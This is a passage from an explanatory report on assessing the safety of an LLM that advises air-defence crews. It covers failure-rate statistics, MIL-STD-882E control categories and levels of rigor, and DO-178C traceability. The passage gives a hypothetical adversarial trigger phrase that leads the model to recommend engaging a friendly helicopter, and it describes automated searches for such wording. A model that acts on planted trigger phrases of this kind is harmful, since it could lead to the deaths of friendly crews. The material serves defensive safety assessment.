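where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often *x* occurs in use. In other words, *p* is the share of real situations in which the model is wrong.

Suppose testers draw *n* situations at random from real use. The chance that the model gets them all right is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence *C* that the error rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials that a model with a rate of *p* would have at most a 1 − C chance of a perfect score:

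(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Showing that fewer than one in a million recommendations is wrong therefore takes about 3 million trials without an error. All 50 batteries together will request only about 1 million recommendations in ten years.

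*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were worse than claimed, a test this long would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true.

### One in a million what?

"One in a million" could refer to a single recommendation, or to ten years of service by one battery or by the whole fleet. The middle columns below show the requirement under each interpretation. The last column shows the matrix rating for a model that makes slightly fewer than one error per million recommendations, assuming every error leads to a mishap.

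| Unit | Recommendations in it | Error rate needed for Improbable | Failure-free trials | Rating of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Improbable: Medium |
| One battery for a year | 2,000 | 5 in 10 billion | 6 billion | 0.2%, Occasional: High |
| One battery for 10 years | 20,000 | 5 in 100 billion | 60 billion | 2%, Probable: High |
| All 50 batteries for 10 years | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 63%, Frequent: High |

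The model is the same in every row, but its risk goes from Medium to High and the amount of testing grows a millionfold. The verbal definitions give yet another answer, Serious, because a 2% chance over a battery's life sounds like "unlikely, but possible", which is Remote.

The battery's life is the most defensible unit because the department's wording refers to the life of an item. A rate per recommendation also doesn't account for how often crews use the LLM. If they consulted it ten times as often, the expected number of deaths would rise tenfold, but the rating would stay the same. Whichever unit the program picks, the record should also give the expected number of errors across the fleet, which here is one in ten years.

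Civil aviation has the same issue with its target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### What one failure does to the sum

If the testers are willing to allow one error, they have to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

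(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C

At 95% confidence this gives n ≈ 4.74/p, so supporting a claim of one in a million now takes about 4.7 million trials. If the program ran only 3 million and saw one error, the data would only support a claim of about 1.6 in a million. Even with the most lenient unit, that moves the mishap from Improbable to Remote and the risk from Medium to Serious. The testers must also decide how many errors they will allow before they start. If they keep adding trials after each bad result until the total looks good, the true confidence is below 95%.

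This arithmetic assumes that nobody repairs the model. Engineers who find that it recommends shooting down a helicopter will want to retrain it or rewrite its instructions, and doing so resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures.

### The classic limits

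In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

They also examined the reliability growth model, a popular shortcut in which engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a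 command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also give a rule for estimating future reliability from a failure-free record when nothing else is known about the system. After a time *t₀* without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If we count recommendations instead of time, the air-defence fleet would have a 75% chance of making its million recommendations without a dangerous error after 3 million perfect trials.

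Part of this problem does not apply to the adviser. Butler and Finelli had in mind flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, and they grant that very slow systems are different if engineers can test them much faster than real time. A battery asks for five or six recommendations a day. If the LLM takes a second for each, one computer can run 3 million trials in 35 days. Showing that the mishap is Remote over a battery's life takes 60 million trials, or about a week on 100 computers. Even the 60 billion trials for Improbable would take only about two years on 1,000 computers. This is expensive, but a defence program could conceivably pay for it.

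The trials also need test cases, however, and a way to mark the answers. Running the same case twice on a frozen model adds no information, so 3 million trials require 3 million different cases. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 28 working years. A simulator can mark the answers automatically, because it has a record of which aircraft are friendly and should not be engaged, but the simulator then becomes the weak point. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, and say that doubts about the test equipment and the marking now limit what people can claim. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit, although other authors often credit them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on the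 evidence that people can collect about it.

### When the enemy chooses the inputs

The formula for *n* holds only if the trials are representative of real use, independent of each other, and all run on the model that will go into service.

An enemy can break the first of these conditions on purpose. In Pai's formula, the enemy cannot change which inputs a frozen model gets wrong, but can change how often those inputs occur. Suppose the phrase "rotary, no squawk, heading home" makes the LLM recommend "engage" and occurs in one situation in 10 million. A test of 3 million random cases would miss it about three times out of four. An enemy who discovered the phrase could broadcast it on the battery's radio frequency whenever a friendly helicopter was returning. The LLM would then be wrong every time, even though the measured rate was correct for the test conditions.

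Running more random trials does little to address this, since the enemy does not choose inputs at random. Testers who play the attacker may find such phrases, but their success rate is a poor guide to how often the phrases would occur in service. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which can be studied in a benign environment, from security, which needs a model of the attacker.

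An enemy can also change the LLM's inputs without knowing it exists, by flying a new kind of drone or jamming the transponders. Test cases will mostly come from exercises and past operations, and the first night of a war may not resemble either. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. For an air-defence system, this is probably the most serious objection to any claimed mishap rate.

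Violations of independence are harder to notice. Every recommendation on a given day depends on the same airspace order, and all 50 batteries use the same model weights, so one badly worded exception could cause errors at every battery at once. Test cases can also be dependent. Suppose a simulator produces 3 million cases by combining 1,000 airspace orders with 3,000 tracks each. If the errors come from the wording of the orders, the program has in effect run only 1,000 trials, which support a claim of 3 in 1,000. Earlier messages that stay in the context also link one answer to the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit their method to models that start each task in a fresh session. The command post could do the same by clearing the context after every recommendation, but the LLM would then lose the information it had built up about a track.

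The third condition is the easiest to meet with a frozen model, as long as the program also freezes the search software. The airspace order changes daily, but it counts as an input, so the test cases have to include many different orders.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Unlike the 3/p rule, Bayesian methods take into account what engineers knew before the test. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which is what most people wanted to know.

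Few assessors can honestly supply a whole prior distribution, but they may be able to say something like "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement like this. It uses whichever prior consistent with the statement gives the least favourable result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies the method to self-driving cars.

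For a run without failures the calculation is short. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at or below a strict goal ε, and let *b* be the looser limit that the program wants to claim. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above *b*. After *n* perfect trials, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the claim is one in a million and the goal is one in 10 million. An assessor who starts out 90% confident of the goal needs about 830,000 perfect trials to reach 95% confidence in the claim, instead of 3 million. One who starts at 50% needs 3.3 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 5.7 million. Prior knowledge can therefore eliminate most of the testing, but even with 90% prior confidence, the stricter targets still require billions of trials. The result can also depend heavily on the prior,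 since an assessor who is already 95% confident of the goal needs no trials at all.

So the prior needs evidence of its own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing it on how many similar systems that passed similar checks proved as good as hoped after long operation. Nuclear protection software might have such a record, but LLMs that advise air-defence crews do not, so a program that put its prior confidence at 90% would be guessing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more hopeful about self-driving cars, where high prior confidence could reduce the required test mileage to a feasible level, but that too depends on having the confidence already.

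Poor records can make the estimate wrong even when the prior is sound. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The air-defence log should therefore separate a wrong "engage" from a wrong "hold", and keep the full input so the judgement can be checked later.

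Another approach is to set the target from the top down and check whether it is achievable. Pai does this for a neural network that spots "No Entry" signs at airports and alerts the pilots. The safety assessment rates a missed alert as minor because the pilots are also looking out for the signs. It allows the network 4 misses in 10,000 flights, which Pai halves to 2 misses in 10,000 signs because an average flight passes two. By the 3/p rule, about 15,000 failure-free trials would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The top-down approach works for modest targets, but even per recommendation, the adviser's target is about 200 times stricter than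 the sign detector's.

### What published scores say about a rare error

Published tests of LLMs are far smaller than any of this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released on 24 November, looks specifically at reliability. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them on 18 models.

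*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. They solved everything when they needed only one success in four attempts. When they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

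Part of that gap would disappear in the command post, because a frozen model doesn't vary between repeated runs. The variants matter more, because soldiers will describe the same helicopter in different words. On the other hand, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and the adviser receives only text.

None of these percentages is an estimate of the adviser's error rate. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so questions that models tend to get wrong are far more common in the exam than they would be in ordinary use. The exam also isn't about air defence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures performance on a fixed set of questions, whereas reliability is the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure, in the mix that real users bring.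 In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, who are engineers from Airbus, Thales and other companies, expect performance to be worse in operation than on the test data, because real life is more varied.

The exam is too small to show that errors are rare, even if its questions perfectly represented real use. If a model answered all 544 questions correctly, we could conclude only that its error rate is probably below 0.55%. At a rate of 0.55%, a battery could receive 110 wrong recommendations in ten years.

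The exam does affect which prior is reasonable. The consistency scores show that the best models still make mistakes on questions that most adults would find trivial. This is good evidence against starting from 90% confidence that a model will read a plain radio report correctly just because it can do research mathematics.

A program without millions of realistic trials must use the verbal definitions, which the department allows when numbers are lacking. Not having seen an error yet does not justify rating it "Improbable." If testers have run 30,000 good cases without a dangerous error, the data support a rate of 1 in 10,000 per recommendation, which allows for two such errors over the life of each battery. The matrix rates that risk as High unless the program can show that something other than the LLM would stop the errors. The department also does not let programs assess software risk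 by probability alone.

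## Setting the software's control category and the level of rigor

MIL-STD-882E sets the *level of rigor*, the depth of analysis and testing that software needs, according to the software's control over the hardware and the severity of the possible mishap. It does not rely on probability to determine the risk of software because, as the Department of Defense argues in section 4.4, most software is specific to one application and has no failure history from which to estimate a probability.

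The argument fits an LLM less well than ordinary code, because testers can measure a frozen model's error rate. But the requirement still applies, and because an enemy can change that rate, the measurement isn't enough evidence on its own.

### From control category to level of rigor

Analysts grade individual functions rather than whole programs. They put each safety-significant function in one of five *software control categories*, then look up the category and the severity in a matrix. The result is the *software criticality index*, shown here in the four right-hand columns:

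| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
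| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

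A low index does not mean that the design is unacceptable, only that the function needs more work. The standard sets the minimum for each index, and also the risk that a program must record if it leaves that work undone:

| Index | Minimum work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
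| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category | None |

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, breaks these lines down into dozens of tasks and marks the indices to which each one applies. Under the guide, analysts use the worst severity a failure could have before any mitigation. The adviser's mishap therefore stays Catastrophic whatever safeguards surround the LLM, and the index depends only on the control category.

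### Three readings of "a human decides"

The operator's role in the air-defence post is compatible with three different categories.

The contractor would probably propose category 4. If the LLM wrongly recommends "engage" and the operator does nothing, no missile launches, so the software, in the Department of Defense's words, "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". The index would be 3, and nobody would have to analyse the design or the code.

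One objection to category 4 is that it covers "safety-related" information, while category 3 covers "safety-critical" information. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities call a function safety-critical if its failure could be Catastrophic or Critical. In a Navy-funded study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) likewise treat category 3 as the best available to software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. The objection isn't conclusive, because the matrix has a cell for category 4 with a Catastrophic mishap, which would be pointless if nothing could fall in it.

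A better objection is that doing nothing is not always safe. Suppose the crew already believes the helicopter is hostile and has begun to engage it. If the LLM fails to recommend "hold", someone has to step in to prevent the mishap, so category 4 no longer fits.

The wording of Category 3 is closest to what the adviser does, since it covers "information of a safety-critical nature used to make critical decisions". But it also requires "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms" for each hazardous condition. The operator is one mechanism at most, and not an independent one if he checks the recommendation against the same expired airspace order that the LLM received. A fire-control interlock that refuses to fire on any track with a valid friendly transponder reply would be independent. But it would not protect a friendly helicopter whose transponder is broken, and the requirement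 applies to each condition separately. For that case the program would need another safeguard, such as conventional software that blocks engagements inside friendly corridors. With safeguards like these, the index is 2.

Category 2 includes displays that call for an immediate, predetermined response from the operator, where a software failure or delay "will allow, or fail to prevent, mishap occurrence". The drafters seem to have had alarms in mind, which prompt an operator to avert a mishap, whereas the adviser's most dangerous output tells the operator to do something that causes one. Still, the description fits the adviser if the crew has a few seconds to act, has drilled to follow the recommendation and has nothing else to check it against, and the index is then 1.

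The choice of category depends on how much time the operator has, what independent information he can see, and what else would stop a wrong engagement. The adviser as described so far has no documented safeguard apart from the operator, so category 2 is the sensible starting point. The program can move to category 3 by building and verifying other safeguards. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend category 3 as the goal for AI functions of this kind, but warn that it is harder to reach than with ordinary software because the AI is often the only part of the system that examines the data.

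The index assigned to one use of a model can also apply to its other uses. At indices 1 and 2, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities require designers to separate more dangerous functions from less dangerous ones. An LLM uses the same weights for everything, so if the crew also has it summarise maintenance logs, retraining it to write better summaries could change its recommendations. Either the whole model must meet the strictest index of any of its functions, or a separate model must do the clerical work.

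### What each task means for a language model

Nagy and Sivapragasam tried applying the grading to AI using a fictional system of two robots that deliver hazardous packages, where handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. They found no gaps in how analysts identify the dangerous functions and assign an index, but concluded that it would "likely be impossible" to perform the full set of tasks that follow for an AI function with a catastrophic hazard. The questions they collected for the Navy's ordnance safety office included what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the neural network works.

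Engineers can write many of the **requirements**. For example, they can require the adviser to recommend "hold" when an airspace order clears the track's corridor, link that requirement to the hazard and choose a test for it. But they cannot write a requirement for every way a soldier might phrase a radio report, and the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities name poor and missing requirements as the main cause of software defects. The usual substitute is a statistical requirement, such as a maximum rate of wrong "engage" recommendations on a defined set of cases. NASA takes this approach in its software assurance guidance for AI, which calls for probabilistic acceptance thresholds, curated benchmarks, and a procedure for human judgement where the right answer is ambiguous. A statistical requirement is legitimate, but it leaves more to testing, which is limited in what it can show about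 rare errors.

**Architecture** causes relatively little trouble. The analysis covers the search software, the program that assembles the context, the LLM, the display, the fire-control computer and the connections between them. Analysts can examine every connection and treat the LLM as a single component that might output any of its three recommendations at any time. If the vendor discloses the model's internal architecture, engineers can also diagram how its mathematical layers are arranged, but no particular layer is responsible for transponder replies or corridors.

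For **design**, engineers can review the standing instructions, the context length, the temperature, and the mechanism that restricts the output to three words. The joint guide's design tasks at index 2 mostly concern interfaces, separation of functions and behaviour under heavy load, and a team can carry out these tasks. Index 1 adds a check that every variable and functional statement in a safety-critical module has a predefined behaviour, but an LLM's weights cannot pass this check.

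**Code analysis** applies only at index 1. Reviewers can look for memory errors or corrupted data in the ordinary code that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. But the joint guide also has reviewers ask whether the code contains any unintended functionality. The weights of a general-purpose LLM do, because the model can perform unrelated tasks such as writing sonnets and translating Portuguese.

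The guide also requires *structural coverage*, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage, required at indices 1 to 3, means running every line at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required at index 1, means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, three tests are enough for an interlock that releases a missile only if the operator has confirmed and the track has no friendly reply. In the first test, both conditions are true and the missile must be released. In each of the other two, a different condition is false and the missile must not be released, which shows that either condition can prevent release by itself.

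The same measure reveals almost nothing about an LLM. The program that runs it consists mainly of loops of multiplications and additions, and a single prompt executes nearly all of them. A contractor could therefore accurately report close to 100% statement coverage after asking the model one question, but the test would have exercised the arithmetic and not the learned behaviour. A reviewer should ask what the coverage figure refers to. Linking code to requirements, which the guide requires from index 3 upwards, has the same limitation. The arithmetic can be linked to a requirement to run the model correctly, but no weight can be linked to the requirement about corridors.

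**Safety testing** is the requirement that carries over best to generative models. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities call for tests of normal operation, timing and failure conditions, and at the two highest levels of rigor they add abnormal and invalid inputs. For the adviser, those would include truncated radio reports, misspelt call signs, contradictory orders and missing transponder data. They also require validation of any simulation that supports the tests, including a simulator that generates and marks millions of cases.

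Testers can also search deliberately for failures. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models to Assure Reliable and Safe Systems*, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues describe Army-sponsored work on a neural network that steers a simulated car behind another car. A search program varied the lead car's movements to find the worst outcomes. It found sequences that made the following car hit the lead car and others that made it leave the road. A similar program could vary the wording of radio reports to look for wording that makes the LLM recommend "engage" for a friendly aircraft. Failing to find such wording would not prove that none exists, but the search is a tougher test than a random sample.

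Werner and colleagues write that the level of rigor is meant to produce an end product that is "fully deterministic". A frozen model is already fully deterministic, so reviewers who make determinism their main criterion will approve systems whose behaviour nobody has analysed.

### Work left undone becomes recorded risk

These requirements do not bar an LLM from a weapon system. If a program does not complete the tasks for an index, the Department of Defense requires it to record the resulting contribution to system risk at the level in the table above. The program manager must then decide in writing whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept the risk. Higher levels of risk require a more senior official to sign.

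If the work is incomplete, the adviser's risk is High under category 2, Serious under category 3 and Medium under category 4. With ordinary software, a manager can improve the rating by paying for more code reviews. Learned weights cannot be reviewed like code, so in practice the manager can only accept the risk or redesign the system so that the LLM falls in a lower-risk category.

Under this rule, good statistical test results also cannot make up for missing analysis. Suppose the program ran enough trials to rate the mishap Improbable, which makes the risk Medium. If the adviser is in category 2 and nobody has analysed the weights, the hazard record must still show a High contribution from the software, which is rated separately from the mishap risk.

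Moving from index 1 to index 2 removes code analysis, MC/DC and the check on every variable, the tasks that make least sense for an LLM. The program still could not link the weights to requirements, so an honest one would record the level of rigor as incomplete, but it would record the risk as Serious instead of High.

Programs can also *tailor* (change) the tasks with the buyer's approval. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities prefer that programs change which index a task applies to, and regard rewriting the tasks themselves as a last resort for special circumstances. Using an LLM is arguably such a circumstance. The danger is that a program deletes code analysis as "not applicable", completes the remaining tasks and reports no shortfall, even though the deletion provides no new evidence about the model. Under the department's guidance, a tailored matrix should meet or exceed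 the original tasks, so a deleted task needs a replacement that provides comparable evidence.

Defects that testers actually find need a rating of their own. An optional appendix to the standard gives example criteria, which count the independent interlocks or human actions that still stand between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap:

| Remaining independent barriers | Risk from the defect |
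|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

Suppose tests show that "rotary, no squawk, heading home" makes the LLM recommend "engage". If only the operator can stop the engagement, the risk is Serious. An interlock that works for aircraft without a transponder reply would reduce the risk to Medium. These criteria suit an LLM well because analysts can apply them without knowing why the model went wrong. But they cover only known defects, and the purpose of analysing software is to find unknown ones.

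### Attempts to repair the standard

The Pentagon has known about the problem for years. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a draft of version F that the Air Force's materiel command wrote in January 2021. The draft's cover letter said that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, that this was "no longer the case", and that version E's guidance on machine learning and AI was "woefully lacking". The draft included some AI safety tasks for contractors, but the planned criticality matrix and criticality index for AI were still under development.

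In February 2021, defence standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group. Its first task was to consider whether a commercial standard could replace MIL-STD-882E. American law requires federal agencies to use commercial standards where practical. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found only one viable enough to evaluate in full. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people.

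In May 2023, the group then turned to the gaps in the existing text, expecting the work to take two or three months. But DeLuca and Vega report that meetings to review the 62 gaps ran from August to October 2024. If the Pentagon's standardisation council approves a revision, the Air Force will prepare version F in increments and then decide what belongs in a version G.

Version F had not replaced version E by June 2026. A standards catalogue then still listed the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is version E with Change 1, as active and most current. Hales lists no edits to section 4.4 in Change 1, and programs that put an LLM into a weapon system are therefore working with software rules from 2012. For testing, they can also use the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental test and evaluation. The guidebook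 is guidance and will probably need updates as the field changes.

Individual services have started revising their own rules. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* reports that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun updating its software safety regulation for AI, including the steps for judging how much control the software has and setting the level of rigor. Her briefing sorts AI into levels, from assisting a human to making decisions that no human can override. The air-defence adviser would be at level 1B, which covers help with human decision-making. This level is a useful description of the adviser's role, but like the phrase "a human decides", it doesn't specify what independent safeguards exist, so it cannot replace the control category.

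### From single-purpose classifiers to a bought model

The Navy's *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) is the most detailed proposal for AI rigor tasks. It sets out 14 tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding and testing. A program chooses one of five levels of confidence. The highest level uses all 14 tasks in all five stages, and the lowest uses only the first four.

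Nagy developed the tasks using the fictional delivery robots. One of the robots' algorithms sorted situations into five classes using 17 attributes, and the team had 15,000 training samples for it. A team can inspect a training set of that size, and several tasks require it to do so. The team must rank the attributes that matter most for each class, compare that ranking with the training data, and tabulate how often important attributes are missing. The questions in Nagy's accompanying paper include where the training data came from and whether an independent party will review it.

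The buyer of a commercial LLM can answer hardly any of this. The vendor holds the training data, which is text rather than a table of attributes. Even full access would not help much, because nobody could say which passages taught the model to interpret "heading home". A program that trains the model further on its own examples of radio reports can apply the data tasks to those examples, but they are only a small part of what the model has learned from.

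Tasks that concern the output apply much better to the adviser, because it has only three possible answers. One such task is building a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the recommendations with the correct answers. The adviser's matrix has nine cells, and the most important one counts the aircraft that the LLM recommended engaging when it should have recommended holding fire. Another task is plotting a curve of false alarms against missed detections as the threshold for a positive answer changes. The program could plot this curve for "engage" if the vendor's software provides the probability of each token, but otherwise it would have only a single point.

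The safety score that Werner and colleagues propose would also work. It weights each kind of result by its consequences. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, one by holding fire on hostile aircraft and the other by recommending attacks on friendly ones. Both are 99% accurate, but the second should score far worse for this hazard. Werner and colleagues present the score for classifiers with two possible answers, so an evaluator would need to group "hold" and "identify further" together as "do not engage".

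Nagy requires that test data be set aside before any developer uses it. The buyer of a commercial model cannot remove cases from its training data, but can adapt this requirement by writing new test cases and keeping them secret. Published exercises and old accident reports make poor test cases because the model may have seen them, along with the right answers, during training.

Nagy asks the program to justify in writing why a function needs AI at all, and says that traditional code should do the job if it can. This step comes before any testing and may be the most important one for an LLM. A single-purpose classifier needs only one such justification, but a general-purpose model can take over more functions without anyone building anything new, so the program should justify each function separately. In the air-defence post, there is a good case for using the LLM to interpret radio reports.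 The case is much weaker for checking whether a track lies inside a corridor whose coordinates are known, because a few lines of ordinary code can do that, with every requirement linked to a line and every line tested.

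## Meeting DO-178C for airborne software

The software rules in MIL-STD-882E apply to every American weapon system. Airborne software often has to meet DO-178C as well, which is stricter about tracing each line of code to a requirement.

### When DO-178C applies, and at which level

The FAA does not certify purely military aircraft, so no American law requires a fighter's software to meet DO-178C. But some military aircraft are versions of airliners, and their makers seek civil certification for much of the design. The KC-46 tanker, for example, is a modified Boeing 767. In other programs, the buyer writes DO-178C into the contract, or the service's airworthiness authority accepts compliance as evidence that the software is fit to fly.

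The U.S. Air Force judges airworthiness against MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of criteria with a section on software. The service's advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns program offices that AI designs "typically do not meet all" of that section's verification expectations, because AI functions can be non-deterministic and the usual testing and analysis may be insufficient for them. Freezing the model solves only the first problem. The advisory doesn't ban AI from safety-critical functions, but it says program offices may need a special architecture and tailored criteria, and should consult the service's experts early.

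The aircraft safety assessment determines the software level under DO-178C. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft's systems, work out the worst effect if each one fails, and assign the corresponding letter level to the software that performs it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) refers to two industry guides, ARP4754A and ARP4761, for the method. The table gives the number of objectives at each level, how many of them need a check by someone other than the developer, and the usual target for failures of that severity on a large civil aircraft.

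| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent check | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Under 1 in 1 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Under 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Under 1 in 1,000, where anyone sets a target |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

The targets apply to aircraft-level failures. Engineers check them mainly by combining the failure rates of hardware parts, while software must meet the objectives in DO-178C instead.

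The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D. Level D does not require checking the detailed design, reviewing the source code or measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. These activities cause the most trouble for a trained model.

The software level also depends on the kind of aircraft. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

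The air-defence adviser is on the ground, where DO-178C would not normally apply. Suppose the program also installs it in an airborne command post, an aircraft whose crew directs the battery's fire. Civil assessments consider how a failure affects the aircraft and the people in it. If the adviser wrongly recommends shooting down a friendly helicopter, the command aircraft and everyone on board are unharmed. A literal reading of the civil method could put the adviser at level E, which has no objectives, especially if the designers keep mission software separate from flight software. MIL-STD-882E would still rate the mishap as Catastrophic. A program that applies DO-178C to software like this should therefore count harm to anyone, which puts the adviser at level A.

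### One requirement, from the aircraft to the code

DO-178C has developers connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Here is how that would work for one rule in a conventional version of the adviser:

1. **System requirement.** The adviser must not recommend engaging an aircraft that has identified itself as friendly.
2. **High-level requirement.** The software must output "hold" if the last transponder reply was friendly and either the reply is less than 10 seconds old or the radar has tracked the aircraft without a break since then.
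3. **Low-level requirement.** A designer names the function, its inputs, their units and the exact comparison. The description has to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.
4. **Code.** The programmer writes a single decision with three conditions, and a reviewer compares it with the low-level requirement.
5. **Tests.** Testers work from the requirements rather than the code. They try replies that are 9.9 and 10.1 seconds old, and also impossible values such as a negative age.
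6. **Structural coverage.** A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercised.

The links run in both directions, so an engineer can start from any line of code and find the requirement it implements. If a line implements no requirement, the engineer has to remove or justify it.

The coverage measure depends on the level. Level C requires *statement coverage*, where every statement runs at least once. Level B adds *decision coverage*, where every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for this rule:

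| Test | Friendly reply | Under 10 seconds old | Track unbroken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Hold |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No hold |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Hold |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the reply was friendly, tests 1 and 3 only in the age of the reply, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the track was unbroken. The result changes within each pair. Three conditions have only eight possible combinations, so MC/DC eliminates few tests here. But a decision with 20 independent conditions has more than a million combinations, and MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests.

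If the programmer forgot the condition about the unbroken track, tests 1 and 2 would both pass and achieve full decision coverage, but test 4 would fail.

Coverage also helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for. If the requirements-based tests never reach some part of the code, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

### The same steps with a language model

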